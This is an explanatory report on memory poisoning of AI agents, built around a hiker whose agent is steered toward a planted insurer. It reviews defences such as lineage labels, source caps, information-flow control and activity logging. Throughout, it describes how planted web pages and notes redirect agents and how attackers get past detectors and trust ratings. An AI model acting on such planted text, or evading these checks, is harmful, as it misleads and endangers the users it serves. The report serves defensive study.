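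*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) provides better evidence for the general approach. Motwani ran six current models through 60 simulated sessions of office work, using software that applied the coarse method and enforced the labels outside the model. Without a defence, 2–93% of the planted items led to a wrong action, depending on the model. With enforcement, none succeeded on five of the models. On the sixth, Llama 4 Maverick, about 5% succeeded, all because the simulated user approved a bad request. However, the planted texts were simple and not designed to get around the defence.

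Motwani also measured how much the defence reduced performance when no attacker was present. MemLineage's scripted tests had shown no reduction. In Motwani's tests, every model handled 86% of requests correctly without asking the user anything, which was 3 to 14 percentage points below its rate without a defence. The drop reached 30 points when the software showed the labels without enforcing them and could merge trusted and untrusted entries. A merged entry took the lower trust level, so the user's own answers became untrusted and later expired, and the agent had to ask for them again. The hiker's budget could disappear in the same way if it were merged with the Corvane note.

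### When the software finds no strong parent

If no parent has a weight above τ, MemLineage gives the new entry level 0. An attacker who can hide the link therefore gets the best possible label. This default is permissive for security, although Ouyang and Hou call it conservative because it doesn't invent an untrusted ancestor without evidence.

They show three ways to exploit it. The software may fail to record the hostile page as a parent. The page's weight may be below the threshold, such as 0.20 when the threshold is 0.30. Or the weights may shrink over several summaries until one link is too weak. In each case, the gate let the attacker's action through.

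The first problem could arise without any effort by the attacker. Ouyang and Hou say their software for connecting MemLineage to an agent treats the most recent batch of retrieved entries as the candidate parents of the next memory. If the agent reads the hut guide, then retrieves ferry timetables before writing its notes, the guide may not be among the candidates. A developer could avoid this by keeping every batch from the session, but that would produce more false labels.

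A stricter setting blocks sensitive actions that rely on a memory with no recorded parent. It stopped the missing-parent attack in the scripted tests, but it also blocked a harmless reminder that the user had saved herself, because her own words have no parent either. Such a memory would need a link to a trusted source or a new confirmation from her. *PerMIT* (2026) makes confirmation the only way for untrusted text to become trusted. The software shows the user the exact text and, if the user accepts it, stores a new trusted copy and leaves the original untrusted.

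Louck's *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that an attacker can defeat a defence that infers lineage from what an entry says by getting the agent to reword the entry or a trusted tool to repeat it. Louck concludes that the software has to label text when it first arrives, based on where it came from. This objection is strong against the judge, which scores the content of the entries, but weaker against the coarse method, which depends only on what was in the context.

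### Fides and NeuroTaint

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) describes Fides, a Microsoft system that tracks untrusted text through an agent and tries to keep it away from the model that plans the agent's actions. When a tool returns such text, Fides stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool, or have a separate model without tools answer a narrow question about it, such as whether an email asks for a meeting.

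Before each tool call, Fides checks the labels against fixed rules. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against Fides. The protection also lowered the share of user tasks completed from 70–99% to 41–59%, depending on the type of work. With a stronger model, o1, Fides completed 54–68%.

Ouyang and Hou point out that Fides's labels last only for one run of the agent. Costa and colleagues' formal model labels data that tools write, but their tests don't follow that data into a later session. Fides could label the hut guide as untrusted when the agent reads it, but have no label a month later for the note the agent wrote from it.

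*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which keeps labels between sessions. It reads an agent's logs after the event and looks for a path from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool call. It first compares the text of the source with that of the call, checking for shared wording and then for similar meaning. If they don't match, a language model judges whether the agent would have made the same call without the source. This can catch a page that changed the agent's decision even if none of its wording appears in the call.

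On the researchers' own benchmark of 400 cases, NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 real flows and raised 16 false alarms. Fides found 108 and raised 106 false alarms, mostly because it counts any path from a source to a tool call as a flow, which makes sense for blocking but not for diagnosis. Most of the flows NeuroTaint missed involved text that the agent had reworded, often several times. With the memory system Mem0, NeuroTaint found 7 of 10 flows.

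NeuroTaint traces influence only after the agent has acted, so it can't prevent the action. It also doesn't sign its labels, so an attacker with access to the memory store could change them. MemLineage addresses both problems, but it has to assess influence when the agent writes a memory, before anyone knows what that memory will later affect.

### Recommendations that never reach the gate

The hiker asked for advice, and none of these gates checks advice by default. Ouyang and Hou consider it correct for the agent to answer a harmless question from a summary of an outside document. Otherwise the agent couldn't use anything it had learned from the web. But the hiker's question about insurance also looks harmless, so MemLineage could label the Corvane note correctly and still let the agent recommend Corvane because of it.

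Fides has the same gap. One of the AgentDojo attacks only tries to make the agent tell the user that a place is gorgeous and worth a visit. Costa and colleagues don't try to prevent this, because the agent takes no action and leaks no data. They note that the text keeps its untrusted label, so an app could show the label to the user or block the answer. Blocking could make the agent much less useful, though.

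Showing the label to the model may not be enough either. In Motwani's tests, when models could see that their only relevant memory was untrusted, Claude Sonnet 5.5 never used it to make a payment or send data (0 of 275 requests), but used it in 74 of 156 requests for a draft. GPT-6 Luna used such memories in 10% of actions and 71% of drafts. Both models used untrusted memories much more often for drafts, which, like recommendations, leave the final decision to the user.

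If the hiker accepts the advice and tells the agent to buy the policy, the gate probably won't stop the purchase either. The name Corvane now comes from her own request, and MemLineage's rules let a new request from the user authorise the recipient of a payment. Xu and colleagues' main threat model explicitly excludes attacks that trick the user into giving a real confirmation.

Lineage can protect her only if she sees it before she decides, perhaps in a line under the recommendation such as "Draws on a page published by Corvane." The software could write that line from the note's record, but it would also need a log showing that it loaded the note for this answer.

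## Trusting a memory by its source or by its wording

A record of each note's source can also help the agent choose between conflicting memories before it answers. Suppose the hiker has mentioned four times that she insures with Tarnholt, another fictional company, but the agent's memory also holds a newer note, taken from a web page, that she insures with Corvane. The agent could believe the claim that is newest, most frequent, most confidently worded or from the best source.

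If the agent judges the notes by date, it favours Corvane. If it counts them, it favours Tarnholt until Corvane gets five notes into its memory. If it goes by wording, it favours Corvane when the user said "I think I'm with Tarnholt" and the web page said "confirmed". If it goes by source, it favours Tarnholt, because the user should know who insures her.

### The rules without an attacker

People change insurers, so the newest statement is often right. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) tested Nous, a memory system that stores a probability for each possible value of a fact and revises the probabilities with every new statement. On 385 questions from LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, Nous did no better than a version that always believed the newest statement. The speakers rarely contradicted themselves, and Nous treated every statement as equally reliable.

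Singh then had a language model rate each statement's reliability from 0 to 1 based on its wording. Confident statements averaged 0.95 and hedged ones 0.23. The table shows the percentage of 60 invented scenarios in which each rule found the current value. The last column shows the results for a language model that read all the statements in order.

| Scenario | Newest | Most frequent | Wording (Nous) | Model reading everything |
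|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable fact with some false statements | 42 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| Reliable and unreliable statements conflict | 25 | 0 | 100 | 83 |
| The fact changes once, with no false statements | 100 | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| The fact has changed only recently | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| False statements confident, true ones hedged | 42 | 50 | 0 | 17 |

Singh wrote the scenarios in the first four rows so that confident statements were usually true. The perfect scores show that Nous can use confidence when it is a good guide, but not that confidence is a good guide in real conversations. An attacker can always create the situation in the last row.

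### Poison that sounds sure of itself

Singh wrote false claims about which database a software project used and worded them as verified facts. The rating model gave them an average reliability of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for hedged versions. This shows that whoever writes the text can set its rating through its wording. Singh both wrote the claims and built the rating system, so the result doesn't show how a commercial product would perform.

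*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with an agent for health records. The attacker sent requests telling the agent to treat one patient's number as another's. A guard model scored each proposed memory on criteria such as code safety and relevance to the question, and the software stored only those with high scores.

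With GPT-4o-mini as both agent and guard, the system rejected all 23 memories that reached this stage. With Gemini-2.0-Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 and gave each a perfect score of 1.0, although 54 of the 82 were poison. A second filter, which drops low-scoring memories at retrieval, would have kept all 54. The scoring also relied partly on the dataset's correct answers, which an agent in a hospital wouldn't have.

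A filter for suspicious wording also does poorly when the false statement is an ordinary sentence. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, added 360 invented chat exchanges to the histories behind 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark for assistants' memories. In one, the user had 15 Spotify playlists instead of the actual 20. The filter in Aegis, Karunanidhi's own memory system, had caught 83% of one set of prompt injections, but it let all 360 exchanges through. The invented exchanges made up about 1.2% of the stored memories and cut the share of correct answers from 85% to 30%.

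### Capping trust by source

In response to the confident poison, Singh limited how much wording can do:

r = min(provenance, content)

Here r is the reliability that Nous uses, "provenance" is the source's rating, and "content" is the wording's rating. If web pages have a source rating of 0.2, a web claim whose wording is rated 0.96 gets a reliability of 0.2. Hedged wording can lower r below the source rating, but confident wording can't raise it above that rating.

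The flood test began with four trusted observations of the true value. The attacker then added between 1 and 50 false ones through a source rated 0.2. The table shows the percentage of 400 trials in which the memory ended up with the false value.

| Rule | 1 false | 3 false | 10 false | 50 false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Most frequent | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Wording | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
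| Source cap | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Singh simulated the belief arithmetic without having an agent read web pages. Most of the results follow directly from the rules. For example, counting statements works against three false ones and fails against ten because there are four true ones. When Singh gave the false source the same rating as the true one, the attack succeeded every time, so the protection comes from the ratings, not from using probabilities.

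### Why repetition fails below 0.5

Suppose Tarnholt and Corvane are the only two possibilities. Nous assumes that a source with reliability r names the right company with probability r and the wrong one with probability 1 − r. By Bayes' rule, a statement naming Corvane changes the odds like this:

new odds of Corvane = old odds of Corvane × r/(1 − r)

At r = 0.2, the multiplier is 0.2/0.8, or a quarter. Each repetition makes Corvane less likely, and fifty repetitions make it extremely unlikely. At 0.5 the multiplier is 1, so the statements have no effect. Above 0.5 every repetition helps the attacker.

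To see how quickly this matters, suppose the two companies start with even odds and each of the hiker's four statements has a reliability of 0.9. Each multiplies the odds of Tarnholt by 9, which gives 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1. Corvane then needs this many statements to overtake:

| Reliability of Corvane's statements | Multiplier | Statements needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.25 | Never overtakes |
| 0.50 | 1 | Never overtakes |
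| 0.55 | 1.22 | 44 |
| 0.60 | 1.5 | 22 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.96 | 24 | 3 |

Singh reports that the defence holds against any number of statements from a source rated 0.5 or lower and fails above about 0.55, which fits these figures. The formula treats every statement as if it came from an independent source. If one Corvane employee writes 22 posts on a forum rated 0.6, Nous counts 22 sources.

The limit of 0.5 applies only when there are two possible values. With n values, Nous divides the remaining probability 1 − r among the n − 1 wrong ones, and the multiplier for Corvane against Tarnholt becomes r(n − 1)/(1 − r), which is above 1 when r is greater than 1/n. A source that picks the right insurer out of ten 20% of the time does better than guessing, so the formula treats its choice of an insurer as weak evidence for that insurer.

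With ten possible insurers, a source rated 0.2 has a multiplier of 2.25, and 22 of its statements would again outweigh the hiker's four. A developer could prevent this by lowering the ratings of untrusted sources as the number of options grows, or by counting everything from one source as a single statement.

### True corrections that arrive through the wrong channel

The cap applies to true and false claims on a web page alike. When Singh sent true corrections through a source rated 0.3, average accuracy in the contradiction scenarios fell from 100% to 54%. Accuracy fell to 21% where there were many false statements and to 88% where conflicts were rare. If Tarnholt stops selling travel insurance and the agent learns this only from a news site, the agent may keep recommending Tarnholt.

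Part of this loss comes from how Nous treats ratings below 0.5. With two possible values, a true statement rated 0.3 multiplies the odds of the value it states by 0.43, so a correction makes the correct value less likely. The same can happen with the user's own statements. If she says "I think I'm with Tarnholt" and the wording is rated 0.25, the cap gives her statement a rating of 0.25 too, and Nous becomes less confident that she is with Tarnholt. Treating every rating below 0.5 as 0.5 would avoid this and still stop the flood, although a correction from a low-rated source couldn't change what the agent believes on its own.

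Karunanidhi found a similar drawback in Aegis, which ranks memories by adding points for similarity to the question and for a trusted source, rather than by calculating probabilities. With the default settings, a trusted source could make up for a similarity gap of up to 0.175. The false memories imitated the wording of the questions and scored 0.32 higher on similarity than the true ones, so source weighting made almost no difference. A stronger setting could make up for a gap of up to 0.544. The table shows how that setting affected the percentage of correct answers.

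| What came from untrusted channels | No source weighting | Strong source weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Only the false memories | 30.0 | 47.5 |
| False memories and harmless, irrelevant ones | 31.7 | 70.0 |
| The true answers, with no attack | 85.8 | 4.2 |

In the last row, the strong setting pushed every memory containing a true answer out of the results. The agent usually said it didn't know, which is better than a false answer but makes the memory useless for those questions. The 70.0% is inflated because the weighting also removed irrelevant memories that would have distracted the model.

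Karunanidhi concludes that adding points for source is the wrong method and suggests limiting how many retrieved memories can come from untrusted channels. This limit would leave room for a true correction without letting planted notes fill the context, but Karunanidhi hasn't built it.

### Trusted tools that repeat untrusted text

A source cap also fails if an untrusted claim arrives through a trusted source. Suppose the hiker's agent uses an insurance comparison tool that the developer has rated 0.9, and the tool displays descriptions that the insurers write themselves. Corvane's claim about its own policy would then get the tool's rating.

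When Singh sent false claims through a trusted tool in this way, the attack succeeded 100% of the time. The success rate fell back to 0% when the claims kept the low rating of their original source. Singh also tried this in a small coding assistant that worked on one software project, with the same results. But Singh leaves to future work a general mechanism for carrying the original rating through every tool, and considers this harder than the belief update.

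Louck built such a mechanism for actions in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*. The software labels each memory by the channel it arrived through, and a tool's output takes the least trusted label among the inputs the agent passed to it. In tests with eight models, an undefended agent carried out the attacker's action in 68% of cases where the attacker had disguised the source of a memory. A rule that judged memories by their content didn't lower that figure. A rule modelled on MemLineage lowered it to 47%, and Louck's labels lowered it to 0%.

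(Louck calls the content rule "SuperLocalMemory-style", but it is a simplified rule that accepts a memory if it looks harmless or if two memories agree. The 68% is not a measurement of the SuperLocalMemory product.)

These labels could still fail when the agent uses the comparison tool. The agent passes the tool only the destination and dates, which came from the hiker, so the inputs are trusted. If the developer has also listed the tool as trusted, Corvane's text comes out labelled as trusted. Louck requires two independent trusted sources before an untrusted memory can justify an action, but the published rule doesn't require them for a memory already labelled trusted. Louck also leaves biased answers out of scope, and they remained common under every defence in the tests.

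### Checking memories against each other

An agent can look for memories that don't fit with the others instead of rating their sources. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) has the model work out what each retrieved memory would lead it to do, then discards any memory whose reasoning departs too far from the rest. The system saves the rejected reasoning as "lessons" and checks later plans against them.

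In tests on health records, poisoned memories changed the final result in 100% of cases without A-MemGuard and in 6–36% with it, depending on the set-up. In a general question-answering test, the rate fell only from 28–54% to 18–43%. According to the paper's summary, A-MemGuard cuts attack success by over 95%. That matches the drop in how often poisoned records got through retrieval in the health-record tests, but the final results improved less.

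The method assumes that most stored memories are honest. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) argues that it therefore fails when an attacker adds enough consistent entries to form a majority. Counting failed in the same way in Singh's flood test. The method is also less reliable when it has few memories to compare. In one set-up, attacks changed the final result in 42% of cases when Wei and colleagues compared two memories and in 4% when they compared eight. With only one memory there is nothing to compare, so the version of A-MemGuard in *MemForm* (2026) skips the check.

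Torres and colleagues add that the method doesn't suit memories that are plain facts, because these contain no lines of reasoning to compare. "Insures with Tarnholt" and "insures with Corvane" are both plain facts. The model could reason from each to a recommendation, but with only one note for each insurer, neither would be an outlier.

The agent could also show the model every note with its source and let it choose which to rely on. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on conflicting information from invented sources. The models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but repeating a claim from the less credible sources could reverse that preference. Schuster's correction reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%.

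### Judging the writer by its record

*SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) bases trust on the past behaviour of each agent that writes to a shared memory. Every agent starts with a trust score of 0.667. Consistent entries raise the score, while contradictions and sudden bursts of writing lower it. If the score falls below 0.3, the software stops the agent from writing or deleting anything.

In a simulation with 200 operations per agent, honest agents ended at about 0.945 and one that planted false memories ended at 0.048. Another agent behaved well for 100 operations before it began planting them, and it ended at 0.249. That is low enough to block it, but it could keep storing false memories until its score crossed the line. The test measured only the scores, so it doesn't show whether anyone got better answers. (The paper also describes a different formula for updating trust from the one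 it tested.)

This approach could catch a hostile agent that shares the hiker's memory with her own agent. It wouldn't help with the hut guide, because her own agent wrote that note and had an excellent record. If false notes about Corvane got into memory first, penalising contradictions would also penalise an agent that later stored the truth.

### Who assigns the ratings

In the Nous tests, Singh supplied the source ratings, and they were always correct. A real product would need a way to set them. Aegis labels each memory by the channel it came through. The user's messages are trusted, while web pages, tool output and other agents' entries are untrusted. A program can request a lower label than its own for what it writes, but never a higher one. Louck also uses channels and assumes that the software has verified who is on the other end.

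Labeling a memory by the channel it came through is easy because nobody has to decide whether the text is true. But the text of a "Summarize with AI" button would be labeled as coming from the user and get the highest rating. A real consumer test and Corvane's fake one would get the same low rating, since both are web pages. Telling them apart would require rating each website, and even that wouldn't be enough for a forum, where Corvane's post and an honest customer's reply would get the same rating.

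## What activity logs can and cannot reveal

If labels and source ratings fail to keep Corvane out of the recommendation, someone can still check what the agent did. Agent software usually keeps an activity log, which lists the agent's operations and their times. A security team might hope to spot a poisoned memory from an odd sequence of operations, without reading anyone's notes.

### What a log usually holds

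OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start time, an end time and a set of named details. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* specifies which details AI software should record. Some are opt-in, meaning the software leaves them out unless a developer switches them on.

| Operation | Normally recorded | Opt-in |
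|---|---|---|
| Call to the model | Model name, length of the input and output, conversation identifier | Developer's instructions, full input, full output |
| Tool call | Tool's name and type, call identifier | What the agent sent to the tool, what the tool returned |
| Retrieval | Identifier of the data source, number of results requested | Query text, list of retrieved documents |

For the hiker's insurance question, an ordinary log might therefore record a model call, a web search, two page fetches, a memory lookup and a final model call. It wouldn't include the search query, the page addresses or the note about Corvane.

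### Lookups that leave no tool call

A log of tool calls records a memory lookup only if the model requested it through a tool. Implicit retrieval leaves no entry. If the same note shaped answers on both OpenClaw and Hermes, the log would show a lookup on OpenClaw, where the model searches its memory, but none on Hermes, which loads memories automatically.

A single-author study from 2026 treats a session as a graph in which each operation is a point, with an arrow wherever one operation's output feeds into another. It states that the log is certain to contain a lookup only if every path from the stored text to the harmful act passes through a logged lookup, so an attacker needs only one path that bypasses logged lookups.

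In the study, which is about data theft, the attacker plants a false rule about where to send emails, and in a later session the agent follows it and emails an outsider. The main comparison used GPT-4.1 and delivered the stored rule in two ways. In one, the model had a memory lookup tool. In the other, the software searched 31 stored records, one of them poisoned, and put the closest matches into the prompt. A detector trained on earlier attacks then looked for a memory lookup followed by an email.

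| How the rule reached the model | Sessions | Successful attacks | Successful attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model called a lookup tool | 60 | 39 | 39 |
| The software added it to the prompt | 60 | 57 | 0 |

The zero was inevitable, because the agent in the second row had no memory tool and so there was no lookup to log. The more informative number is 57, which shows that the attack works well without one. The two set-ups also ran on different software, so the table doesn't prove that implicit retrieval makes an agent easier to attack. (An attack counted as successful if the email went to any unauthorised address, even one the attacker hadn't planted.)

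The 39 out of 39 result is part of a larger pattern. Across eight groups of tests in which a lookup tool was the only way to get the attacker's address, the agent used the tool first in all 289 successful attacks. This is expected, because an agent can't send an email to an address it doesn't have. But the 289 attacks came from only 87 distinct scenarios, and no group had enough of them to rule out exceptions in up to 10% of cases.

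A log can also fail to show the agent saving a memory. In 24 of 28 successful attacks without a lookup, the log showed the agent saving something before it sent the email. When the researcher repeated the test and recorded what the agent saved, it was the attacker's rule in all 37 cases checked. But agents also saved something first in 22 of 33 harmless sessions. In 53 other successful attacks, the software handled both storage and retrieval, and the log contained neither a save nor a lookup. The hut guide would leave a similar gap in the log of an agent that condenses each session into notes and loads them automatically.

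### Order is weak evidence of influence

A log of tool calls gives the order of events, but it doesn't show which information the agent acted on. In one experiment, the researcher put the false rule directly into the context and stored only harmless facts in memory. In 12 of 40 successful attacks, the agent looked up some of those facts and then emailed an outsider. A memory attack produces the same sequence, so an investigator would wrongly suspect the stored facts.

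An agent can also retrieve a poisoned memory and not follow it. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini looked up a memory before sending their email in all 20 of their sessions, but never sent anything to the attacker. In another test, the software delivered a poisoned record to GPT-4.1 every time, usually as the top result. The model followed it in all 60 meeting follow-ups but in none of the 60 compliance reports. So if a log shows that the software loaded the Corvane note, the note may or may not have affected the recommendation.

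Even the order of entries in a log can be unreliable, because a model can request several tools at once. The log might list a lookup before an email draft even though the model requested both together, before seeing the lookup's result. This problem affected up to 140 of 324 sessions in one set with GPT-4.1.

It's also easy to read too much into a missing lookup. Earlier versions of the study said that agents stop consulting memory when the information is already in front of them. The researcher withdrew this after a direct test. With the rule in both memory and context, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 each retrieved it in 108 of 108 sessions. The agents in the earlier tests hadn't retrieved the rule because it wasn't in memory. (The prompts in all these tests told the agent to check its memory, so the results don't show how often it would do so unprompted.)

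### Why the pattern makes a poor alarm

A simple rule that flags any session with a memory lookup before an email caught 1,879 of 1,919 successful attacks, or 98%. It also flagged 40 of 601 sessions in which no data leaked, or 7%. Those 601 sessions were all attacks that a defence had blocked or the model had refused to carry out, so the 7% doesn't measure how often the rule would flag ordinary use.

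The researcher then tested 13 models in 4,160 harmless sessions. The agent had to email its own team, and in most sessions it could look up stored facts such as meeting times and deadlines. The detector flagged every session in which a lookup came before an email, which was 24.7% of sessions when the lookup was optional and 57.6% when the instructions required it. Looking up a deadline and then emailing colleagues about it is what a useful assistant should do, but it looks the same as the attack in the log.

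Choosing a different model doesn't reliably solve this. With a tool that fetched facts by their exact names, GPT-4.1 caused no false alarms, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini models caused them in 76–100% of sessions. But with a tool that searched memory by meaning, GPT-4.1 looked something up before emailing in 33 of 40 harmless sessions.

How many alarms are real also depends on how common attacks are. Let p be the share of sessions with a successful attack, t the share of those attacks that the detector flags, and f the share of harmless sessions that it flags. Bayes' rule gives:

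share of alarms that are real = t·p / (t·p + f·(1 − p))

Suppose 1% of 10,000 sessions contain an attack. With t = 0.98, the detector catches 98 of the 100 attacks. With f = 0.247, the lower of the two false-alarm rates, it also flags about 2,445 of the 9,900 harmless sessions. About 3.9% of the alarms (98 of 2,543) are therefore real. The table gives this percentage for other attack rates.

| Sessions with an attack | Real alarms, lookup optional | Real alarms, lookup required |
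|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30.6 | 15.9 |
| 1% | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 0.1% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.01% | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Nobody knows the true attack rate for personal agents, but 1% is probably an overestimate for most users. Even at that rate, the detector could flag no more than about 1% of harmless sessions if at least half of its alarms were to be real.

Earlier versions of the study recommended using the pattern as a first filter, then checking whether the email was going outside the organisation. The researcher has since tested that check on harmless tasks that involved writing to clients, suppliers and auditors, and it flagged all 129 emails. The check flags every outside address and every task required one, so this result was guaranteed, but it shows what would happen in a business that writes to customers. Requiring both a lookup and an outside address still flagged 58 of the 129, or 45%.

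The researcher therefore withdrew the recommendation. A claim that the filter would save 42–75% of closer inspections didn't justify keeping the recommendation, because that figure doesn't measure how many of the remaining alarms are real. The researcher now treats the lookup as necessary for this kind of attack but not as a sign of one. That conclusion seems solid because it depends mostly on how common harmless lookups are. The exact rates are less certain because they come from one researcher's simulated office tasks and no other lab has replicated them.

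### Advice leaves even less to flag

Every attack in the study ends with an agent sending something to an outsider, but a biased recommendation involves no unusual action. When the hiker asks about insurance, an uncorrupted agent searches the web, looks up her preferences and writes an answer. An agent with the Corvane note takes the same steps in the same order. There's no outside recipient to check, and it's normal for an answer about insurance to name an insurer.

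An alarm triggered by a memory lookup would give the security team no new information if the agent consults its memory before every personal recommendation, good or bad. In that case, t and f both equal 1, and the formula gives the share of real alarms as p/(p + 1 − p), which is just p.

Planted search results are no easier to spot. A fetch of Corvane's comparison guide looks like any other fetch, and a default log doesn't include the page's address. If the developer has turned on logging of tool arguments and results, an investigator can see which pages the agent read, but still has to work out which are fake.

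A log can still help rule out a cause. If memories can reach the model only through a logged lookup, and the log for the insurance question shows no lookup, then no stored note affected the answer, and planted search results become a more likely explanation. The same log would not rule out a stored note on Hermes, where memories can reach the model without a logged lookup.

### Recording retrieval as its own event

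Software can log every retrieval, including those the model didn't request, which closes the gap left by implicit retrieval. OpenTelemetry's retrieval span is suited to this. For the insurance question, it could record that the software requested five notes from the hiker's memory, and list each note's identifier and relevance score. An investigator could then see that the Corvane note was among them, even though the model never made a tool call.

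The list of notes is opt-in, so with the default settings the span would show only that the software had consulted her memory. Under the format, each listed note should include at least an identifier and a score, but the text is optional. If the agent later merges or deletes the note, its identifier may no longer match a stored note, so the memory system would need to keep its own permanent record, such as MemLineage's log of signed entries.

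The log should also record writes to memory, since the hut guide corrupted the agent's memory a month before the hiker asked about insurance. In April 2026, OpenTelemetry's conventions listed eight types of operation, including retrieval and tool calls but none specific to memory. If the model saved a note with a tool, the log could include the tool call, but there was no obvious place to record a note written by a separate memory manager. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* announces that the conventions have since moved to a new location, and TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI systems, says they now cover memory operations.

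Shared names for these operations would help too. When the lookup tool in one of the data-theft tests had an unfamiliar name, the detector caught none of 38 successful attacks on GPT-4.1. After the researcher set it to treat the new name as equivalent to the old one, it caught 33. A product update that renames a tool could disable such a detector without anyone noticing.

Better records would help reconstruct how a particular recommendation was made after somebody has questioned it, but they wouldn't make the alarm more accurate. Software that loads memories automatically may do so in every session, so logging each retrieval would make the pattern even more common in harmless use.

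A developer can also log the full input to the model. The Corvane note would appear there however it was retrieved, although it might not be labeled as a memory. Logging the full input captures the most evidence, but it also takes up the most space and exposes the most about the user.

### What fuller logs cost

OpenTelemetry advises against capturing instructions, inputs and outputs by default. It cites storage costs, legal requirements, and the need to keep people who monitor the software from seeing users' data.

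A year of full model inputs from one user can fit on a laptop, but a large service would need far more storage. Suppose each model call has an input of 20,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), or about 80 kilobytes of text. An agent that makes ten calls per question and answers 20 questions a day would produce 16 megabytes of input a day, or almost 6 gigabytes a year. A service with a million such users would produce about 6 petabytes a year. Storing each passage only once would reduce the total, because the software resends the conversation so far with every call. A list of note identifiers and scores takes up far less space.

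For products in everyday use, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately and putting only a reference to it in the log. The company can then let engineers read the log without letting them read conversations. Putting the content in the log itself is better suited to testing, before real users' data is involved.

Many services also keep spans for only a sample of their sessions. A sample is enough to find out why an assistant is slow, but if the service keeps 1% of sessions, the spans from the hiker's insurance question are almost certainly missing.

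Privacy is a harder problem than storage. A personal agent's memory may include illnesses, debts and family matters, and a log of retrieved notes keeps a second copy of whatever was relevant to each question. If the hiker deletes a memory, the copy in the log may remain. Even a log without the notes' text reveals something, since a question that retrieves a note from a folder called "health" is probably about her health. According to the data-theft study, a company with such logs has to decide how long to keep them, what to remove and who may search them. TrueFoundry points out that OpenTelemetry can describe how to record this content, but whoever runs the software must make those decisions.

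Some precautions also destroy evidence. If the company removes names from the log, it might remove "Corvane" too. If it deletes logs after 30 days, the record of the hut research could be gone by the time the hiker asks about insurance. One compromise is to keep the identifiers of notes and pages for a long time and let the user decide how long to keep the text.

### What current software supports

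Developers can already produce some of these records. According to Greptime (2026), which sells a database for monitoring data, one line of code adds OpenTelemetry records to a Python program that uses OpenAI's models. Community libraries cover Anthropic's models and Amazon's Bedrock service. Developers have to turn on the recording of prompts and answers separately.

That line of code records calls to the model. If the agent's own software fetches notes from a database before making the call, the developer may have to add a record for that step by hand. OpenTelemetry similarly advises developers to add records for any tool calls that automatic recording misses.

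Tools built for particular agent frameworks can record more of an agent's activity. TruLens' *Semantic Conventions* describes wrappers that turn a framework's internal events into retrieval and tool spans, and connections that do the same for coding agents. Developers can add their own spans for anything the framework doesn't expose.

TrueFoundry reports that OpenTelemetry's conventions are still marked "Development", so their names and fields may change. OpenTelemetry also tells libraries built on older versions of the conventions to keep using those versions by default, so updating a library may not be enough to get the newer types of record.

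All of this is for developers, and it's unclear how many consumer assistants record memory retrieval this way in late 2026. Companies that do record it don't have to show users the records. Copilot lets users view their saved memories, but a list like that wouldn't show the hiker which notes her assistant loaded when she asked about insurance.

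## Tracing a suspect recommendation back to its cause

Before she pays, the hiker reads Corvane's policy and finds that it excludes mountain rescue. She wants to know why her agent recommended it. Either planted web pages or a planted memory could have produced the recommendation, and she needs to know which, because she can report the pages but would have to remove the planted memory from her agent.

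### The records an investigator needs

An investigator would work backwards from the answer. The search results show whether other insurers appeared and where Corvane ranked. The query matters too, because a false memory can distort it. An agent that has loaded "prefers Corvane" may search for "Corvane travel insurance Norway" and get a list full of Corvane's pages, which an investigator who hadn't seen the query would mistake for search poisoning.

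Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, survey 71 works on tracing what agents do. They want each memory to carry its source, its date, the agent that wrote it, how that agent transformed the original, and any later changes. Each retrieval should record the query, the notes it returned, whether those notes were still valid, and what they went on to affect. Adding the web side gives a minimum record for the insurance question:

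| Record | What it shows | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Her question, the answer and the model version | What the agent recommended, and for what request | Nobody can repeat the question under the same conditions |
| Search queries | Whether the agent looked for insurers or for Corvane | A search distorted by a false memory looks like a poisoned web |
| Results as returned, in order, with snippets | What else the agent could have chosen | A new search returns a different list, perhaps without the planted pages |
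| Copies of the pages it opened, or at least hashes | What the agent read | If Corvane rewrites a page, nobody can check what the agent read |
| Notes loaded, with their wording at the time | Whether stored memory reached the model | Implicit retrieval leaves no other sign, so nobody can rule memory out |
| Origin and parents of each note | Who first made the claim | A remark from the hut guide looks like her own preference |
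| The model's full input, in order | What a rerun has to reproduce | A rerun only approximates the original session |

If a planted memory caused the recommendation, these records would show a neutral query, a fair list of insurers and the note "Norway trip: insurance with Corvane". Parent links would lead from that note to the hut research and then to Corvane's guide. If planted pages caused it, no loaded note would mention insurance, and three of the results would rank Corvane first. The investigator would still have to find out who wrote those three pages, which the agent's records can't show.

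The records may also be open to doubt. Wang and colleagues found no reported protection against later changes to the records in any observability or provenance system in their main comparison. A user who suspects the assistant's maker would have to trust the maker's log.

### Cited sources and actual causes

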